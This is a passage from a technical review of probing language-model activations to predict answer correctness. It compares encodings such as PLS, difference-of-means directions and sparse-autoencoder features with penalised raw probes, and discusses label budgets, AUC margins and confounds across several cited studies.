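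When Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment on ELMo's lowest layer, a neural-network probe got 93.7% accuracy on the real task and 96.3% on the control task, which uses random tags. The layer seemed to represent the random tags better when judged by accuracy, but not by description length, because the random tags needed 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of the ten probe settings they tried on this layer, while description length was shorter for the real task in all ten.

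This measure suits the comparison between raw probes and encodings because it favours methods that predict well from few labels. It also penalises overconfidence, which AUC doesn't measure. A probe that gives the true label a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the total, so an unpenalised logistic probe on separable data could easily need more bits than sending the labels directly. The total also depends on where the encoder comes from. If it comes from other data, Alice and Bob can both have it from the start without adding any bits. If it comes from the same labels, as with PLS, they have to refit it after every block, and learning it adds bits to the total.

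### How precise a test AUC is

Researchers with few labels also have few test answers, so their test score is uncertain. Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula gives the standard error of an AUC from its value and the numbers of correct and incorrect answers. When those two numbers are equal, the 95% margins are roughly as follows.

| Test answers | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.80 | AUC 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.15 | ±0.12 | ±0.10 |
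| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.09 | ±0.07 |
| 500 | ±0.05 | ±0.04 | ±0.03 |

With 50 test answers, the raw probe's measured AUC of 0.88 is consistent with a true AUC from 0.78 to 0.98, and the encoding's 0.80 with one from 0.68 to 0.92. Testing both on the same answers makes the comparison more precise, since an unusually hard test set lowers both scores. If the errors of the two scores have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error on their difference is about 0.10 with 50 answers and 0.07 with 100, so a difference of 0.08 is only just detectable with 100. Many of the differences people want to interpret, such as the one between a four-number and an eight-number encoding, are likely to be smaller.

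Subhnil and colleagues estimate their intervals by resampling whole problems, which avoids treating several attempts at one problem as independent evidence. Before evaluating their probes, they also decided to count an improvement over a simpler method only if it reached 0.05 AUC.

### The code-correctness study

Di Cicco's experiment shows how these checks work with a few hundred labels. Qwen3-4B passed the unit tests on its first attempt at 178 of 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Each of the 50 random splits put about 355 problems in the training set and 89 in the test set, with the same proportion of passes in both. The probe, which used an activation from one of the top eight layers, had an average test AUC of 0.881.

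Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, which looks far too narrow beside the table above. The interval is for the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks, with each task appearing in about ten of the test sets. It reflects how much the random splitting matters, but is a poor guide to how the AUC would change with 444 different tasks. Hanley and McNeil's formula suggests a margin of about ±0.035 for that, even if every task counted once as a test case. The signal is still clear with the wider margin, but a difference between two good probes might not be.

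The choice of layer barely affected the AUC. In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUC was between 0.876 and 0.878 for layers 29 to 33 and at least 0.873 for the other layers tested. The nested procedure selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8.

Prompt length was a more serious concern, because a logistic regression given only the number of tokens in the prompt had an AUC of 0.657. Three non-linear models did no better with the same input. To see how much the probe depended on length, Di Cicco regressed each of the 2,560 activation values on prompt length within the training set, subtracted the predicted part from the training and test activations, and trained the probe again. The AUC fell to 0.842, so most of the probe's advantage over chance does not depend on a linear effect of length. The adjustment leaves other shortcuts in place, including the problem's difficulty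 level and topic. It may also remove some real signal, because longer problems may be harder for reasons that are reflected in the activations.

Even the study's "raw" version includes PCA, so the results are weaker evidence about raw activations than the label suggests. With 355 training tasks, PCA can keep at most 354 directions, however many numbers the activation has. That limit alone would not prevent memorisation, because by Cover's count an unpenalised probe could still fit most random labellings of 355 tasks if more than about 180 directions were left after PCA.

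The penalty probably did much to limit overfitting. In all 16 splits where the procedure chose layer 30, it also chose C = 0.001, the strongest of the five penalties available, so an even stronger one might have done better. Di Cicco reports no training AUC and no results for a probe without PCA or with a negligible penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a compressed and heavily penalised probe can work with 355 labels, but not how badly a probe without those constraints would have overfitted.

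### Signals that were available without the probe

A probe can pass every check so far and still be redundant, because the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens it might produce already give some warning of errors. Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal remains after removing that information. The probes in those experiments predicted the model's loss on each token of Wikipedia text, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

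On the smallest GPT-2, the probe's score had a rank correlation of 0.514 with the loss. Carmichael then used regression to remove the part of both rankings that the model's top token probability and the length of the activation vector could predict, which lowered the correlation to 0.289. Also controlling for the entropy of the output probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, lowered it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls alone removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%.

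A stricter version of the test also controls for the output of a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's activations. On GPT-2's best layer, a correlation of 0.140 remained, about half of what remained after the basic control. The middle layers therefore contain information that this network could not recover from the last layer.

These percentages concern next-token loss and don't carry over to a probe for correct answers, but the same check can be used. One can compute the AUC of the model's own answer probability, then add the probe's score and see whether the combination ranks held-out answers better. Di Cicco tested the probe against prompt length but not against any measure of output confidence. This matters particularly for encodings because, if much of a raw probe's signal is output confidence, an encoding could match the probe's AUC by keeping that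 signal while losing the additional information that would justify training a probe.

Features of the text a model writes can also predict correctness almost as well as its activations. Subhnil and colleagues had Qwen3 models of two sizes solve hard maths problems and trained a small transformer on activations from across the reasoning to predict whether the final answer was right. It reached an AUC of 0.81 for both sizes. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checked its work and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the 0.05 margin fixed in advance. Adding its score to the text features improved prediction, so the activations held some information that those features lacked. A logistic regression on the same eleven features did worse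 than the tree-based classifier, so using it as the baseline would have made the probe's advantage look larger.

An overall AUC also averages over different kinds of error. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by restarting the model from intermediate points in its reasoning. At a cutoff of 0.5, the larger model's probe missed 47% of the errors that another attempt could have fixed, but 81% of those where the reasoning became unrecoverable partway through.

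### When a null result means too few labels

Scarce labels can also hide a real signal. Di Cicco asked whether the change in activations between a failed program and the model's attempted repair differs when the repair works. Of the 266 tasks that failed at first, the model fixed 14 on the next attempt and only six more in the three attempts after that. Di Cicco drew no conclusion, because 14 successes are too few to estimate a reliable direction in 2,560 dimensions.

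The Gaussian example suggests that the test could easily have given a chance-level result even if the signal were almost perfect. Suppose the successful and failed repairs were so well separated that an ideal classifier would have an AUC of 0.98. A difference-of-means probe trained on four-fifths of the data (11 successes and 202 failures) would have an expected AUC of about 0.65. With only three successes in the remaining fifth, the measured AUC would have a 95% margin of about ±0.35.

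In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning on 30 maths tasks and tested whether the model would explicitly correct it. Each task had five versions. In one, the claim appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in the others it was repeated as a user's message (in two forms), a tool's output or a stored memory. A logistic probe on the resulting 150 vectors, each with 8,192 numbers, predicted the outcome on held-out tasks with 57.3% accuracy, the same as always predicting "not corrected". Chen and colleagues concluded that these vectors do not linearly encode the outcome of individual trials.

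Their other results cast doubt on that reading. The model corrected the claim in 17% of tasks when it appeared only in its own reasoning, and in 70% when it appeared as a stored memory. Predicting the usual outcome for each version, with no other information, would have been right 65% of the time. The text behind each vector included the wrapper that distinguished the versions, and Chen and colleagues found that the vectors shifted slightly with it. The probe therefore failed to use information that was very probably in its input. Its exact agreement with the majority rule suggests that it may have predicted "not corrected" every time, which an ordinary penalty can cause when the vectors differ so little. Training the same probe to identify the version would have been a useful test. If it had failed, its failure to predict corrections would be weak evidence that the vectors lacked the relevant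 information.

A probe can give consistent results across training runs even when it has too little training data. Carmichael varied the number of tokens used to train a probe on a small Qwen model whose activations have 896 dimensions. With fewer than about 450 tokens per dimension, or roughly 400,000 in total, the probe's correlation barely changed between runs but stayed close to the level Carmichael treats as no signal. Above 600 tokens per dimension, it rose to a clearly positive value.

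## The case that a few dimensions generalise better

If correctness affects activations only by moving their average, as in the Gaussian example, and only along a few directions, a probe gains nothing by putting weight on the other directions. The noise it picks up there can also reduce test accuracy, which fell from 0.93 to 0.68 in that example.

This is the best argument for small encodings. If it is right, the probe's test score should rise as the encoder adds directions that carry signal, then fall once the new directions carry only noise. Cho and colleagues found this rise and fall in 11 language models. But the way PLS builds its directions could also explain the fall, and that explanation doesn't favour small encodings.

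### The difference of means and what it ignores

The case starts with the difference of means, θ, which is the difference between a model's average activations for true and false statements. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied it on the LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements, such as which country a city is in, that the models very probably had the information to classify as true or false.

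Marks and Tegmark preferred difference-of-means probes to logistic regression because they worried about interference from features unrelated to truth, not because labels were scarce. If such a feature's direction is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the feature. The tilted probe may classify well, but it no longer points along the direction that represents truth in the model. They found that difference-of-means probes generalised about as well as other probes, and that changing activations along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's output.

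For new examples from the same source, however, they recommend tilting θ by replacing it with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations around their class averages. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method from the 1930s. It uses directions in which correct and incorrect answers have the same average.

A toy activation with two numbers shows why such directions can help. The first number is y + u, where y is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and u is noise with variance 1 (for example, from the topic of the question). The second number is u alone. Only the first number has a different average in the two classes, so the difference of means gives no weight to the second and gets an AUC of 0.92. Subtracting the second number from the first leaves exactly y, which raises the AUC to 1. The argument for small encodings therefore holds only if the other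 directions share little noise with the ones that carry the signal, or if there are too few labels to learn how to cancel that noise.

### PLS step by step

PLS begins with the difference of means and adds corrections of this kind one at a time. Put the training activations in a table X with one row per answer and one column per number, and subtract each column's average. Let y now be the list of labels, also with its average subtracted. Then:

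1. Compute each column's covariance with the labels and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖.
2. Score every answer along that direction, t = Xw.
3. Subtract from each column whatever a linear regression on t predicts, so that X becomes X − t(tᵀX)/(tᵀt).
4. Go back to step 1 with the new X, until there are k scores per answer.

In the toy example, the first direction selects the first number, so t₁ = y + u. The best linear prediction of u from t₁ is t₁/2, and subtracting it leaves (u − y)/2 in the second column. This remainder covaries with the labels, although u did not. The second score is t₂ = (y − u)/2, and t₁ + 2t₂ = 2y, which separates the classes perfectly.

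PLS needed two dimensions here even though the signal shifts only one number, so the best number of PLS dimensions does not measure how many separate ways a model represents correctness. For any k, a linear probe on k PLS scores is still one weighted sum of the original activation's entries, so it uses one direction in the full space.

Once they have the encodings, Cho and colleagues can replace logistic regression with a two-centroid rule. They average the encodings of the correct training answers and of the incorrect ones. If a new encoding lies at distance a from the correct average and b from the incorrect one, its score is

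confidence = e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b)) = σ(b − a)

so an answer with a = 1 and b = 3 gets 0.88. The rule has no weights to train, though PLS has already used the labels to find the space in which it measures distance. It also ignores how much each score varies. In the toy example the difference between the centroids weights t₁ and t₂ in the ratio 2:1, where the ideal ratio is 1:2. The AUC is still above 0.99.

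### The sweep over dimensions

Cho and colleagues tested models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA's supplied answers. They trained a logistic regression (C = 0.1) on the encoding, using five-fold cross-validation with folds grouped by question. The average test AUCs were as follows.

| Model | 1 dimension | 3 | 8 | 32 | Best (dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.758 (3) |
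| GPT-2 Medium | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.763 | 0.676 | 0.790 (3) |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.673 | 0.791 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.847 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.813 | 0.895 (4) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.814 | 0.858 | 0.873 | 0.810 | 0.873 (8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.861 (3) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.919 (5) |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.896 (5) |
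| Mistral 7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.902 (4–5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.931 (2) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.939 | 0.951 (2–4) |

Performance peaks somewhere between 2 and 8 dimensions for every model and then declines. The exact peak means little, since scores at neighbouring dimensions usually differ by less than the variation between folds. The decline from the peak to 32 dimensions ranges from 0.012 in Qwen2.5 14B to 0.137 in GPT-2, and it tends to be larger where the signal is weaker. Estimation noise would produce that pattern, because the same amount of noise obscures a weak signal more. The results also become less stable as dimensions are added, with the standard deviation between folds on GPT-2 rising from 0.003 at one dimension to 0.034 at 32.

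The peak scores are probably slightly too high, because Cho and colleagues chose the layer and the number of dimensions by their average score on the held-out folds. To check this, they ran nested cross-validation on two models. It gave an AUC of 0.905 on Qwen2 7B and 0.788 on GPT-2 Large, compared with 0.910 and 0.761 for an encoding fixed at eight dimensions. But a fixed encoding involves no choice of dimension, so this comparison doesn't measure the inflation from picking the best one. The choice of layer matters more than the number of dimensions. In one model, the AUC of a five-dimensional encoding was 0.52 at the first layer and 0.92 at the best, while going from one to five dimensions at the best layer added only 0.06.

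### Other datasets and smaller label budgets

The pattern could be specific to TruthfulQA and its popular misconceptions. To check, Cho and colleagues repeated the sweep on Qwen2 7B with three more datasets: SciQ (science questions), FEVER (factual claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA. They fitted a new encoder for each dataset and used layer 20 throughout.

| Dataset | 1 dimension | 5 | 12 | 32 | Best (dimensions) |
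|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.892 | 0.929 (12) |
| SciQ | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.948 | 0.942 | 0.967 (3) |
| FEVER | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.963 (5) |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.902 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.851 | 0.914 (2) |

A small encoding works well on all four datasets. On SciQ, the plain difference of means is within 0.004 of the best score. The decline is clear on CommonsenseQA, but on FEVER, with only 300 examples, it could easily be noise. The best encoding for TruthfulQA now has 12 dimensions and an AUC of 0.929, compared with 5 dimensions and 0.896 for the same model in the main sweep. The change in the best number of dimensions is unimportant, since 12 dimensions are hardly better than 8 (0.924). The rise of 0.033 in the best AUC matters more, because it shows how much these scores depend on details of the set-up.

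On three of these datasets, the model's output was almost as informative as its activations. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2 7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the score. The AUC was 0.952 on SciQ, 0.931 on FEVER and 0.925 on CommonsenseQA, where it slightly beat the centroid rule (0.914). On TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to elicit confident mistakes, it was 0.477. A probe's large advantage over the model's own judgement therefore depends on questions of this kind.

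Compression is supposed to help most when labels are scarce. Cho and colleagues fitted an eight-dimensional PLS encoder and a classifier on balanced subsets of the TruthfulQA labels, again with Qwen2 7B.

| Labels | Centroid rule | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

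An AUC of 0.83 from 50 labels is a good result. But both columns use the encoding, so the experiment can't show that the encoding helped without a probe on the raw activations. At the smallest budget, the encoding barely compresses anything, because ten centred activations span at most nine directions and eight PLS dimensions keep nearly all of them.

The centroid rule's small lead at 200 and 400 labels may come from ignoring the variance of each PLS score. PLS scores are uncorrelated on the training answers, so least squares on those scores differs from the centroid rule only by dividing each score's weight by its variance. This division gives more weight to low-variance scores, which are often the ones PLS estimates worst, so the centroid rule relies on them less.

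Cho and colleagues conclude from the centroid rule's success that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly by a shift in their averages. In eight PLS dimensions, the centroid rule did at least as well as logistic regression in eight of nine models, and nearest neighbours, a kernel classifier and a convex-hull method didn't improve on it. On Qwen2 7B, allowing each class its own covariance raised the AUC only from 0.913 to 0.921. But these tests all used the PLS encoding, and PLS selects directions by differences in averages. It would not favour a direction in which correct answers were more spread out than incorrect ones but had the same average.

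### Why the curve falls

If PLS runs until no directions are left, linear regression on its scores gives the same fit as ordinary least squares on the whole activation. For two classes, that fit has the same direction as LDA. The sweep therefore starts at the difference of means and moves towards LDA. Each added direction corrects for more of the shared noise but also adds estimation error.

Other results in the paper by Cho and colleagues fit this description. For all nine models they tested both ways, one-dimensional PLS and a difference of means on the full standardised activation had the same AUC to three decimals. LDA on the full activation did badly. On GPT-2, the AUC was 0.718 with one PLS dimension, 0.758 with three, 0.621 with 32, and 0.549 with LDA. On Mistral 7B, the corresponding AUCs were 0.860, 0.899, 0.849 and 0.805.

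Cho and colleagues attribute LDA's poor scores to its use of a single direction and to differences between the two classes' covariances. The first reason can't be right for linear probes, because a linear probe on eight PLS scores also amounts to a single direction. Estimation error is a simpler explanation, because on GPT-2, LDA has to estimate and invert a 768 × 768 covariance matrix from about 1,300 training answers.

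The centroid rule scored 0.057 higher on average in eight PLS dimensions than in the full space. This gain is better evidence for correcting shared noise than for removing dimensions, because the full-space rule is already equivalent to a one-dimensional encoding, and moving to eight dimensions adds directions. Cho and colleagues instead attribute the gain to PLS discarding noisy dimensions.

A ridge penalty can give a similar compromise without an encoder. Relaxing the penalty from very strong to almost zero moves the probe from the difference of means to ordinary least squares, the same two extremes, by a different route. As the penalty is relaxed, a ridge probe on the full activation would probably also improve at first and then get worse. The PLS sweep shows that a nearly unpenalised fit overfits these data. But stopping PLS after a few steps is itself a form of regularisation, so the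 sweep does not show that an encoding does better than a well-penalised probe on all the dimensions.

Cho and colleagues also ran what they describe as a causal test of dimension, and it too suggests that a few dimensions work better. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation and then swaps k of the rotated numbers between a correct and an incorrect answer. Training favours rotations for which the swap flips a classifier's prediction. AUC peaked at between 1 and 5 dimensions in all five models, which Cho and colleagues take as agreement with the PLS result.

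| Model | Best AUC (dimensions) | AUC at 32 dimensions | PLS AUC at 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 | 0.621 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.944 (2–3) | 0.935 | 0.881 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 | 0.843 |

With this method, going to 32 dimensions costs GPT-2 only 0.027, compared with 0.137 for PLS. If the extra dimensions were harmful in themselves, both methods should suffer about equally. Much of the damage in the PLS sweep therefore seems to come from how PLS fits them. (The test is also causal only in a limited sense. It runs on stored activations and changes the prediction of a classifier, not the behaviour of the language model.)

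In a steering experiment, Cho and colleagues added the learned direction to the activations while the model wrote its answers. Across six models, the error rate changed by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points between the strongest steering one way and the strongest steering the other way. On Gemma 2 2B, however, a control direction at right angles to the learned one changed the error rate by 4.5 points the opposite way, more than the learned direction's 2.8. The learned direction therefore has some influence on the answers in most of the models, but the experiment used a single learned direction throughout, so it doesn't show how many directions matter.

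Experiments that delete directions are harder to interpret. When Cho and colleagues removed the correctness direction found by an adversarial method called RLACE, probes fell to chance in all five models they tried. With another method, INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction it found, probes still had AUCs of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 deletions. Deleting one direction can reduce linear probes to chance for any yes-or-no label, so the RLACE result doesn't show that correctness is low-dimensional. If the deleted direction is the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, the two means become equal, and no linear probe can do better than chance on the data used to compute them. INLP probably leaves signal behind because overfitted classifiers point well away from the difference of means, so each deletion removes only part of that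 difference.

### Full-width probes in the same paper

The direct way to test whether a few dimensions generalise better is to compare an encoding with a penalised probe on the full activation. Cho and colleagues report scores for both, but in tables that are hard to reconcile. The first two columns of scores below come from their main probe results and the PLS sweep. The last two come from a separate comparison of the centroid rule with an unspecified "linear probe".

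| Model | Full-width probe | Best PLS in the sweep | Centroid rule, 8 dimensions | "Linear probe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.758 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.84 | 0.790 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.84 | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.895 | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.91 | 0.873 | 0.902 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.861 | 0.889 | 0.859 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
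| Qwen2 7B | 0.94 | 0.896 | 0.913 | 0.916 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.902 | 0.924 | 0.912 |

The full-width probe beats the best PLS encoding in all nine models, by 0.044 on average. The paper describes the probe as a logistic regression with C = 0.1 on the last-token activation at each model's best layer, with folds grouped by question. In the other comparison, which also grouped the folds, the eight-dimensional centroid rule beats the linear probe in eight of nine models, by 0.015 on average.

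Both results could be true if the linear probe in the second comparison is not the full-width one. Cho and colleagues don't state its width or layer. It scores 0.754 on GPT-2, far from the full-width probe's 0.80 and close to the 0.756 they report elsewhere for a logistic probe on eight PLS dimensions. On GPT-2 Medium, though, the linear probe scores 0.770 and the eight-dimension probe 0.784, so the match is not close enough to identify it.

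Scores for what should be the same probe also vary between tables. A logistic probe on eight PLS dimensions of GPT-2 Medium, tested on TruthfulQA with grouped folds, has an AUC of 0.763 in the sweep and 0.709, 0.784 and 0.787 elsewhere. On Qwen2 7B, the range is 0.885 to 0.924. Different layers or samples may explain the variation. An average difference of 0.044 between two tables is therefore weak evidence, even when it has the same sign in all nine models. Only one comparison states both widths and keeps everything else the same. It tests the probes on other datasets, and the encoding did better.

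Compression also didn't prevent a near-perfect fit to the training data. In a check on reworded answers, Cho and colleagues trained on PLS encodings from Qwen2 7B and got an AUC of 0.998 on the training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The test answers differed in both question and wording, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone. But the high training score is what we would expect from the earlier argument about PLS, since the encoder was fitted using the training labels.

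### A direction from fifty questions

The simplest version of the few-dimensions view uses a single direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, estimated one from fifty multiple-choice questions. They scaled every activation to length 1, subtracted the average activation of a question's wrong answers from that of its right answer, and averaged the result over the fifty questions:

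δ = average over questions of [ h(right answer) − average h(wrong answers) ]

If every question has the same number of wrong answers, this is exactly the difference of means. Anything a question contributes equally to all its answers cancels out, so fifty questions provide more information than fifty unrelated answers would. To answer a new question, Armstrong and colleagues compute δ·h for each option and choose the option with the highest value.

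Armstrong and colleagues tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy was 61.1% with the direction, compared with 41.0% when choosing the option the model gave the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was between 72.5% and 81.2% with the direction and between 28.7% and 39.5% without it. The wrong answers in the formula are essential. When the researchers subtracted the activation for an empty answer instead, the resulting direction mostly represented the presence of an answer. It was much more consistent from question to question, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge with the same Qwen model fell to 35.1%.

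Choosing among options is easier than judging one answer alone, because differences between questions don't matter. When Armstrong and colleagues pooled 1,999 pairs of question and answer from ARC-Challenge, the direction had an AUC of 0.693, and the model's own probabilities had 0.578. (They also read the 0.693 as the share of questions on which the right answer outscores all three wrong ones. Their own figure for that is the 61.1% above.)

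The most relevant result for small encodings is that one direction did as well as a full-width probe when labels were few. Armstrong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same 200 activations, four for each question, and its accuracy was within 2.1 percentage points of the single direction's in every model and on both benchmarks. The regression's thousands of weights therefore neither helped nor hurt it much. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the average captures all the information about correctness that fifty questions can provide, but a tie between two methods can't establish that, since an encoding of three or four dimensions might beat both.

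They also found no benefit from doubling the calibration set to 100 questions. Accuracy stayed at 60.6% on the small Qwen model and fell from 67.8% to 65.6% on Gemma 2 2B. But in the label-budget experiment by Cho and colleagues, the centroid rule was still improving between 200 and 400 labels. The results may differ because a single direction takes fewer labels to learn than an eight-dimensional encoding. A modest improvement could also have gone undetected, because a test on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

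Both methods are much worse at predicting correctness when the model generates the answers itself. Armstrong and colleagues had a model generate five answers to each of a set of trivia questions and used the direction from ARC-Challenge to choose among them. It chose a correct answer 35.3% of the time, slightly below the 36.0% accuracy of the model's default answers. Perfect selection would have reached 46.7%. They attribute the poor result to the mismatch between short calibration answers and longer generated ones. Cho and colleagues avoided differences in wording by having Qwen2 7B answer CommonsenseQA with a single letter. Their five-dimensional encoding, fitted on supplied answers, had an AUC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the letters the model chose.

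## The case that a regularised probe on the raw activations is enough

A penalty on a probe's weights limits overfitting, as an encoding does, but doesn't require choosing in advance which activation directions to discard. If a low-variance direction predicts correctness well, the probe can still use it. On this view, the right response to an overfitted raw probe is usually to strengthen the penalty rather than encode the activations.

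### Shrinking directions instead of dropping them

Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares while penalising the squared length of the weights, λ‖w‖². To see what the penalty does, take the table of centred training activations and compute its singular value decomposition. This gives the same directions as PCA, each with a singular value s that measures how far the activations spread along it. (s² is the variance along the direction multiplied by the number of answers.) Ordinary least squares would put some weight on each direction. Ridge regression multiplies that weight by

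s² / (s² + λ)

PCA followed by least squares multiplies it by 1 if PCA keeps the direction and by 0 if it doesn't.

The sum of these factors is the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how much freedom the penalty leaves the probe. Without a penalty, the sum equals the number of directions in which the training activations vary at all, and it falls towards zero as λ grows. Here are the factors for a made-up activation with six directions.

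| Singular value s | s² | Ridge, λ = 1 | Ridge, λ = 100 | PCA, 3 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 20 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Effective degrees of freedom** | | **5.25** | **2.45** | **3** |

With λ = 100, the ridge probe still has six weights but less freedom to fit the data than a probe on three PCA directions. A penalised logistic probe behaves similarly, although its shrinkage has no formula this simple.

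Ridge regression's smooth penalty and PCA regression's sharp cutoff often give similar results. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) proves that PCA regression has at most four times the expected error of ridge if it keeps exactly the directions that ridge multiplies by at least 1/2. The proof compares the two methods in each direction separately. Where PCA keeps a direction, ridge retains at least half of the weight, and so at least a quarter of the variance that comes from estimating it. Where PCA drops a direction, ridge loses more than half of the weight, and so has at least a quarter of PCA's squared bias.

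There is no such limit the other way round. In Dhillon and colleagues' counterexample, one direction contains all the signal and a great many weaker directions contain none. If the useful direction has variance 10 and there are 1,000 useless ones with variance 1, their formulas give ridge regression about 127 times the error of PCA regression, even at the best λ. A penalty strong enough to suppress the useless directions also shrinks the useful one. This is the situation that supporters of small encodings have in mind, with the extra condition that the signal lies where the variance is largest. (The theorem and the counterexample both concern predictions for the training inputs, so they are only a rough guide to new answers.)

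### Where the signal has to be

The penalty fails in that counterexample because the useless directions are numerous and only ten times weaker than the useful one. In the earlier Gaussian example with 50 strong directions, the other 4,046 were 100 times weaker. A raw probe trained on 200 labels had a test accuracy of 0.92 there, and the best possible was 0.93. A penalised raw probe is therefore enough when the signal lies in high-variance directions and the other directions together add little noise.

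If all directions have the same variance, the penalty cannot favour the useful ones. Dobriban and Wager (2015) analysed this case in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* for a ridge-penalised version of linear discriminant analysis. The probe does worse than an ideal classifier because it has to estimate both the class averages and how the activation's entries vary together. An infinitely strong penalty turns the probe into the difference of means, which eliminates the loss from the second estimate. The loss from estimating the class averages remains, and it held the accuracy to 0.68 in the equal-variance example with 4,096 dimensions and 200 labels.

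According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), an infinite penalty is best for two Gaussian clouds of equal size, however many examples there are, while a finite penalty is best for clouds of unequal size. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) also found that a penalised classifier can in some cases match the best possible performance, in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*.

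PCA would fail in the equal-variance case too, because it selects directions by their variance, which is the same in every direction. An encoder can do better only if it uses information about the signal's location from outside the 200 labels.

The penalty has its clearest advantage over PCA when low-variance directions are useful. Dobriban and Wager studied activations with 500 entries in which neighbouring entries are strongly correlated and the signal is spread evenly over all directions. The low-variance directions are then the most informative, because they contain as much signal as the others and less noise. Suppose that neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, the signal has a squared length of 1, and there are 500 training examples. Their formulas then give these accuracies:

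| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 50% |
| Infinite penalty (difference of means) | 62% |
| Best finite penalty | 98% |
| Ideal classifier | 99.9% |

A classifier restricted to the 250 highest-variance directions could reach only about 91%, even with unlimited labels. *Dimensionality reduction, regularization, and generalization in overparameterized regressions* (2020) explains why for regression, counting any signal in the directions PCA drops as bias, separate from the error caused by having few examples. More labels reduce that error but not the bias. PLS would lose less of the signal because it uses the labels to choose its directions.

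Nobody has established which of these models best describes correctness in real activations. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, PLS outperformed the plain difference of means, which suggests that some useful directions do not stand out in the class averages. A mildly regularised probe can use such directions as well.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of penalised raw probes with encodings. Its encodings contain information from outside the labelled data, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from large amounts of unlabelled text. If some of those features matched the concept a probe was meant to detect, the probe might need very few labels.

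Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and recorded activations from the last token of each text, mostly at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each task had at least 100 test examples, and the average was 1,945. They trained five types of baseline:

- logistic regression with a ridge penalty, trying ten values of C from 0.00001 to 100,000
- PCA with up to 100 directions, followed by logistic regression without a penalty
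- nearest neighbours
- boosted decision trees (XGBoost)
- a small neural network

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on 16 or 128 SAE features. The SAE converted each activation into about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features, and the probe used those whose average values differed most between the positive and negative training examples. The regression was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

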